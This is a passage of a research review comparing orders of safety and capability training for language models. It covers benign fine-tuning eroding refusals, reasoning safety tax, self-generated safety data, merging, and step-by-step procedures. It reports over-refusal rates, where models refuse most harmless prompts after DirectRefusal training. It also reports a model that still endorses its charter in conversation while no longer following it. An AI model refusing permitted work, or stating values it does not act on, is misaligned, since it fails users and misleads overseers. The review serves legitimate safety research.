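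Mid-training determined how the models interpreted these ambiguous examples. When the two aims later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter in mid-training. But when the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%, even though the replacements contained only a few tens of thousands of tokens, compared with 190 million in mid-training.

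In conversation, the model described and endorsed the charter as before. A test of a model's stated values could therefore miss a large change in its behavior, which is a reason for caution about the multiple-choice results in *Alignment Pretraining*.

The type of later training mattered too. In another model, fine-tuning on ambiguous examples left the charter version 34 points more likely to follow the charter than a control. After RL on the same kind of task, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points.

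The charter setting is artificial and has little to do with harmful requests. Still, the result fits Hiratani's worst case, in which familiar inputs now require different outputs. The GSM8K experiments are a much easier test of earlier training because mathematics problems don't involve decisions about whether to refuse. A company whose records include even a few cases of staff doing what the model learned not to do may see much less benefit from earlier training.

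### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

The early-training projects differ from the experiments with harmful results in several ways at once. Guo and colleagues' small dose was 256 explicit refusals, added to a finished model. *Safety Pretraining* and *Safety Mid-Training* used many more examples, in more varied forms, before the model became an assistant. Most of those examples explained why a request was harmful. The table lists the closest test of each difference.

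| Difference | Test that comes closest to varying it alone | Was the result measured after benign fine-tuning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | The same reflections throughout pretraining or only at the end (Minder and colleagues) | No | Early was better for values, late at least as good against jailbreaks |
| Amount | No extra refusals, 256 or about 10,000 (Guo and colleagues) | Yes | The small dose usually did harm, the large one usually helped |
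| Variety | Safe answers to the same prompts, from one fixed sentence to many styles (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | Varied answers lasted longer |
| Reasons or refusals | None | No | Unknown |

The test of variety is the best controlled, because the harmful prompts were the same throughout. In the test of amount, the larger amount of safety data probably also contained more varied refusals.

It is unclear how much the stage of safety training matters, even though the pretraining projects succeeded. In the one comparison that held the data fixed, starting early gave better results for values but not for resisting jailbreaks. In *Safety Mid-Training*, mid-training alone was enough to produce large gains. No pretraining experiment has given two models the same safety data at different times and then put both through the same benign fine-tuning.

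There is only indirect evidence that teaching a model reasons lasts longer than teaching it refusals. In *Safety Pretraining*, adding moral education to the refusals lowered the ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K from 25.1% to 20.0%, but it also added new text in a new format. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the knowledge, intent or consequences from their documents and reasoning made models less safe, but they measured this before any fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues found that explanations are a poor substitute for examples. When they replaced the demonstrations of some rules in the mid-training documents with the same number of tokens of description, the models followed those rules less often.

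A direct test could train two copies of a base model on the same harmful prompts and final refusals. The first copy's training data would also include the reasons for each refusal, while the second's would include an equally long and varied passage that gave no reasons. Both copies would then go through identical fine-tuning on mathematics. If the first copy ended with a lower ASR and refused no more harmless requests than the second, the reasons would be the likely cause.

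## In what order should safety and capability training be done?

A developer can train for safety before capability, after it, alongside it, or before it with a short safety repair at the end. Later training tends to overwrite earlier training, so the order mostly determines which abilities are at risk. The evidence favours including some safety data in every stage over having a single safety stage. However, no published study appears to have compared all four arrangements using the same data.

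A customer who receives an aligned model cannot change the order of its training, because the safety training is already done. The customer can choose only how to fine-tune the model and whether to repair it afterwards.

### Safety first

Models given safety training first usually learn later tasks about as well as they would have without it, but can lose much of their safety. When Ung and colleagues trained models in both orders, the models forgot safety tasks far more than capability tasks.

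Reasoning training can make a safety-trained model much more harmful. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model with s1.1-32B, a version that other researchers had trained to reason at length before answering. The Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful questions, and s1.1-32B to 60.4%. Harmful answers therefore became 3.6 times as common, an increase of 43.7 percentage points, which the paper misreports as 43.7%. Two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model reached 50.7% and 29.5%, so the damage seems to depend heavily on the reasoning data. These figures measure how much of its safety training the Qwen model forgot. They do not show how harmful a Qwen model without safety training would have become after the same reasoning training.

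Changing the method of safety training may not help. When Guo and colleagues aligned a Llama model with DPO instead of SFT, its attack success rate (ASR) still rose from 0% to 67% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples.

### Safety last

Doing safety training last protects refusals from the developer's own capability training, though not from a customer's later fine-tuning. DeepSeek used roughly this order for its R1 reasoning model, adding a second stage of reinforcement learning (RL) for helpfulness and harmlessness after the reasoning training. The main risk is that the safety stage weakens reasoning.

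To measure this drawback, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They compared DirectRefusal, a dataset that answers every harmful question with the same short line of reasoning and then a refusal, with SafeChain, which has long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. The first three tests in the table cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a broader set of mathematics problems.

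| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

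DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as the original Qwen model. For LIMO-32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points without making the model any safer.

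This loss is a form of alignment tax, since it appears immediately after safety training. Some of it may come from the short reasoning in DirectRefusal rather than from the refusals. A control model trained on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would separate the two effects.

### Safety examples in the model's own words

SafeChain did the least damage to a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek's output, lowering its GPQA score by one point. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety examples may do less harm when they resemble what the model would write itself. However, this model also became only slightly safer. Two methods from 2026 build on this idea.

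The first is to have the model rewrite existing safety examples. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model, restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, keeping the original text whenever the rewrite ran too long or commented on the rewriting task. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to an average of 38.3% of harmful prompts across three tests.

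| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the examples reduced the drop in reasoning scores from 39 points to 9 with DirectRefusal, but only from 17 to 14 with STAR-1, which already contained detailed reasoning. The improvement with DirectRefusal may therefore come partly from replacing one fixed line of reasoning with longer and more varied text. Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning scores improved as they increased the share of rewritten examples.

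In the second method, from *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its safety examples from scratch. A frozen copy of the model receives each harmful prompt with an added instruction to refuse because the prompt is harmful. The copy also answers harmless prompts, without that instruction. A separate safety classifier discards unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest.

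Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason for using the model's own answers. For a given prompt, let p be the model's distribution of answers, α the share of them that the classifier accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of the accepted answers alone. Let r be the distribution of answers in a safety dataset, all of which the classifier accepts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between r and p then splits into two parts:

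KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first part does not depend on who writes the examples. If the classifier accepts a quarter of the model's answers, the first part is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. The second part is zero only if r matches the distribution of the model's own accepted answers, so another author's examples increase the total whenever their distribution differs. Telling the model to refuse also changes its distribution, so THINKSAFE may not reach the minimum on harmful prompts. The result applies to the training data and does not guarantee that training on them will preserve the model's reasoning.

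Reasoning ability mostly survived in the experiments. The safety average in the next table combines harmful-answer rates on three tests with the over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Model and training | Safety average | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, before | 48.2% | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, DirectRefusal | 43.9% | 83.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, THINKSAFE | 29.7% | 6.4% | 44.0% |
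| Qwen3 1.7B, before | 35.3% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 61.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, THINKSAFE | 17.4% | 2.0% | 64.4% |

DirectRefusal made both models refuse most of the harmless test prompts, but it lowered reasoning scores by only 1 to 4 points, compared with 31 and 39 points in the s1.1 models. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, whereas the other two teams fine-tuned all the weights. The models also differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of the reported safety tax may come from aggressive training.

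### Safety and capability together

Joint training keeps rewarding safety while the model learns other things. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a version of this for a model built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles text and images. After supervised training on long reasoning, the model goes through two stages of RL. The first rewards only general capability, and the second rewards safety, human values and general capability together.

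The lab gives three reasons for this order:

- Models tend to forget safety when they later train on complex tasks, so safety training should come after the main capability training.
- Safety tasks are often simpler than long reasoning problems, and keeping capability in the second stage stops the simpler tasks from overwriting what the model learned in the first.
- A more capable model understands difficult prompts better, which should help it recognise risks.

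Other experiments support the first reason. The third is less certain, because s1.1-32B became much less safe as it became much better at reasoning. Greater capability may make safety easier to teach, but it does not make a model safe without further safety training.

Safety training is not strictly last in this recipe. The next stage rewards shorter reasoning and still includes safety data, but the final stage teaches the model to search for information and rewards accuracy and well-judged confidence. Shanghai AI Lab reports that the model improved on its starting point by an average of about 47% on safety benchmarks and 13% on general ones. Those figures cover the whole recipe, so they don't measure how much the order contributed.

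Zhao and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of mixing. Removing the safety prompts from RL reduced safety far more in their base model than in their mid-trained one, so safety data during RL matter most when the model has had little earlier safety training. The drawback of joint training is that the two objectives can conflict at each step, though gradient projection can reduce this.

### Long agent pipelines

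Models that act as agents often go through many training stages, and each stage can undo what earlier ones taught. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics, web-style search, online customer service and instruction following, in that order. The table shows the model's score on one test per skill after each stage.

| Latest stage | Mathematics | Search | Customer service | Instruction following |
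|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Customer-service training erased nearly all the earlier progress in mathematics and search. The paper's formal description puts safety alignment after all these stages, just before release, but the experiments do not include that stage or measure safety. They support a late safety stage only by analogy. If search skills can disappear this easily, refusals taught before the agent training might disappear too.

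A final safety stage could also improve or harm the agent's other skills. Instruction-following training more than doubled the search score but lowered the customer-service score by 4 points. Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as RL. A final safety stage that uses RL might therefore do less damage to other skills, although nobody has tested this in their pipeline. Wang and colleagues describe a similar plan for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which has a light final round of RL for safety, over-refusal and style, with some science and coding data kept in to preserve reasoning.

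The team recovered much of the lost skill by using earlier checkpoints as teachers. The final model wrote answers, and the checkpoint from the stage relevant to each prompt guided its choice of tokens. This raised the mathematics score to 21.3 and the search score to 45.2, while the customer service score fell by about 2 points. A safety-trained checkpoint could also serve as a teacher, but the team did not test one.

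### A short repair afterwards

Restoring refusals can take very little data. Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 benign ones, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. With their settings, five passes over 10 examples take about 10 weight updates. Xie and colleagues also found that 10 examples were enough to teach a reasoning model to refuse.

The repair usually had little effect on general ability, but it was followed by a drop in accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, in the copies that had both 10,000 extra refusals and full fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.8% for Llama and from 78.6% to 65.5% for Qwen. With LoRA, it fell by less than one point.

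Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal after the repair, or whether the model kept what it had learned from the benign data. The repair may also be fragile, because it uses fewer examples than the 256 extra refusals that usually backfired in the same study. Anyone who fine-tunes the model again should retest it and may need to repair it again.

### Gentler fine-tuning, replay and merging

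A customer may be able to avoid much of the damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca with different training settings. Large learning rates and small batches damaged safety the most. They also tried replay, which mixes safety examples into the new data, and a running average of the model's weights. They rated instruction following from 1 to 10.

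| Method | ASR after Dolly | ASR after Alpaca | Instruction following after Dolly | Instruction following after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 18.5% | 4.46 | 4.98 |
| Best settings | 4.6% | 8.1% | 4.89 | 4.67 |
| Replay | 4.8% | 9.8% | 4.30 | 4.97 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 3.1% | 4.33 | 5.38 |

Better settings worked about as well as replay and needed no safety data. LoRA reduced the ASR after fine-tuning on Dolly to 3.7%. However, these ASRs come from a keyword test that counts any answer containing a listed refusal phrase as safe. On complex but harmless prompts, the model with the best settings scored 74.8% and the LoRA model 73.3%, compared with 80.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the apparent safety may therefore be over-refusal.

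The results for weight averaging are the best in the table but the hardest to explain. At each step, the method calculates

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

With η = 0.25, the setting Kim and colleagues found best, the original weights make up only about a millionth of the average after ten steps (0.25¹⁰). The average should therefore be almost the same as the fine-tuned weights, and the formula alone cannot explain the large gain in safety.

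The choice of data can matter as much as the method. Fine-tuning with ordinary settings on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, left the ASR at 0%. A customer should therefore measure the damage before assuming the model needs a special method.

Merging is simpler, because it combines two finished models. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, calculated

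merged weights = (1 − λ) × aligned weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

where λ is between 0 and 1. They tested three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use, with three random seeds. Fine-tuning raised the ASR in every case. Merging often brought it back close to the aligned model's level while keeping or even improving performance on the new task. It also restored most of the general instruction-following ability that Llama had lost.

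Curvature helps explain why merging two sets of weights can work so well. Suppose the safety loss is lowest at the aligned weights, the task loss is lowest at the fine-tuned weights, and each rises with the square of the distance from its minimum. A merged model that lies a fraction λ of the way from the aligned to the fine-tuned weights then has λ² of the safety damage and keeps 1 − (1 − λ)² of the task improvement. At λ = 0.5, it has 25% of the damage and 75% of the improvement, and at λ = 0.7, it has 49% and 91%.

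Real losses are less regular, and merging can fail. When Wang and colleagues averaged the checkpoints from their four agent stages, the customer-service score fell from 29.6 to 11.8. They were combining four models with different skills, which is harder than merging one fine-tuned model with its own starting point. Merging also requires access to both sets of weights, which a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service may not have.

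### A procedure for developers

"Tested" means at least one experiment supports the step, usually on models of up to about 8 billion parameters. "Inferred" means the step follows from other results but nobody appears to have tested it directly.

1. Start safety training before the model becomes an assistant, using varied examples that include harmless requests. (Tested: models with safety mid-training ended safer after later fine-tuning.)
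2. Keep some safety data in later supervised and RL stages. (Tested.)
3. If a separate safety stage comes last, let the model write or rewrite the examples. Use LoRA or a low learning rate. (The first part is tested, the second inferred from differences between studies.)
4. Measure ASR, over-refusal, reasoning and any agent skills before and after every stage, and keep each checkpoint. (Inferred.)
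5. Before release, put the finished model and a version with less safety training through the same benign fine-tuning, and compare their final ASRs. (Inferred as a routine check. The comparison itself is the standard test for net harm.)

### A procedure for customers

1. Before fine-tuning, measure the aligned model's ASR, its over-refusal on harmless requests from the intended field, its score on the new task, and one or two general abilities. (Inferred.)
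2. Do not add a short round of refusal training first. (Tested: 256 extra refusals usually left models less safe after full fine-tuning, with mixed results for LoRA.)
3. Fine-tune with LoRA, or with a lower learning rate and a larger batch. Try a small run first. (The settings are tested, the small run is inferred.)
4. Mix in safety examples if they are available. (Tested.) Include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to limit over-refusal. (Inferred.)
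5. Repeat all the tests from step 1. If the ASR has risen, merge the fine-tuned weights with the aligned ones at several values of λ. (Tested.) Choose among them using both the ASR and the task score. (Inferred, since Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance alone.)
6. If merging is impossible or not enough, train briefly on 10 to 50 safety examples. (Tested for ASR.) Then check over-refusal and the new task again. (Inferred.)
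7. Repeat the tests after any further fine-tuning, even on harmless data. (Inferred.)
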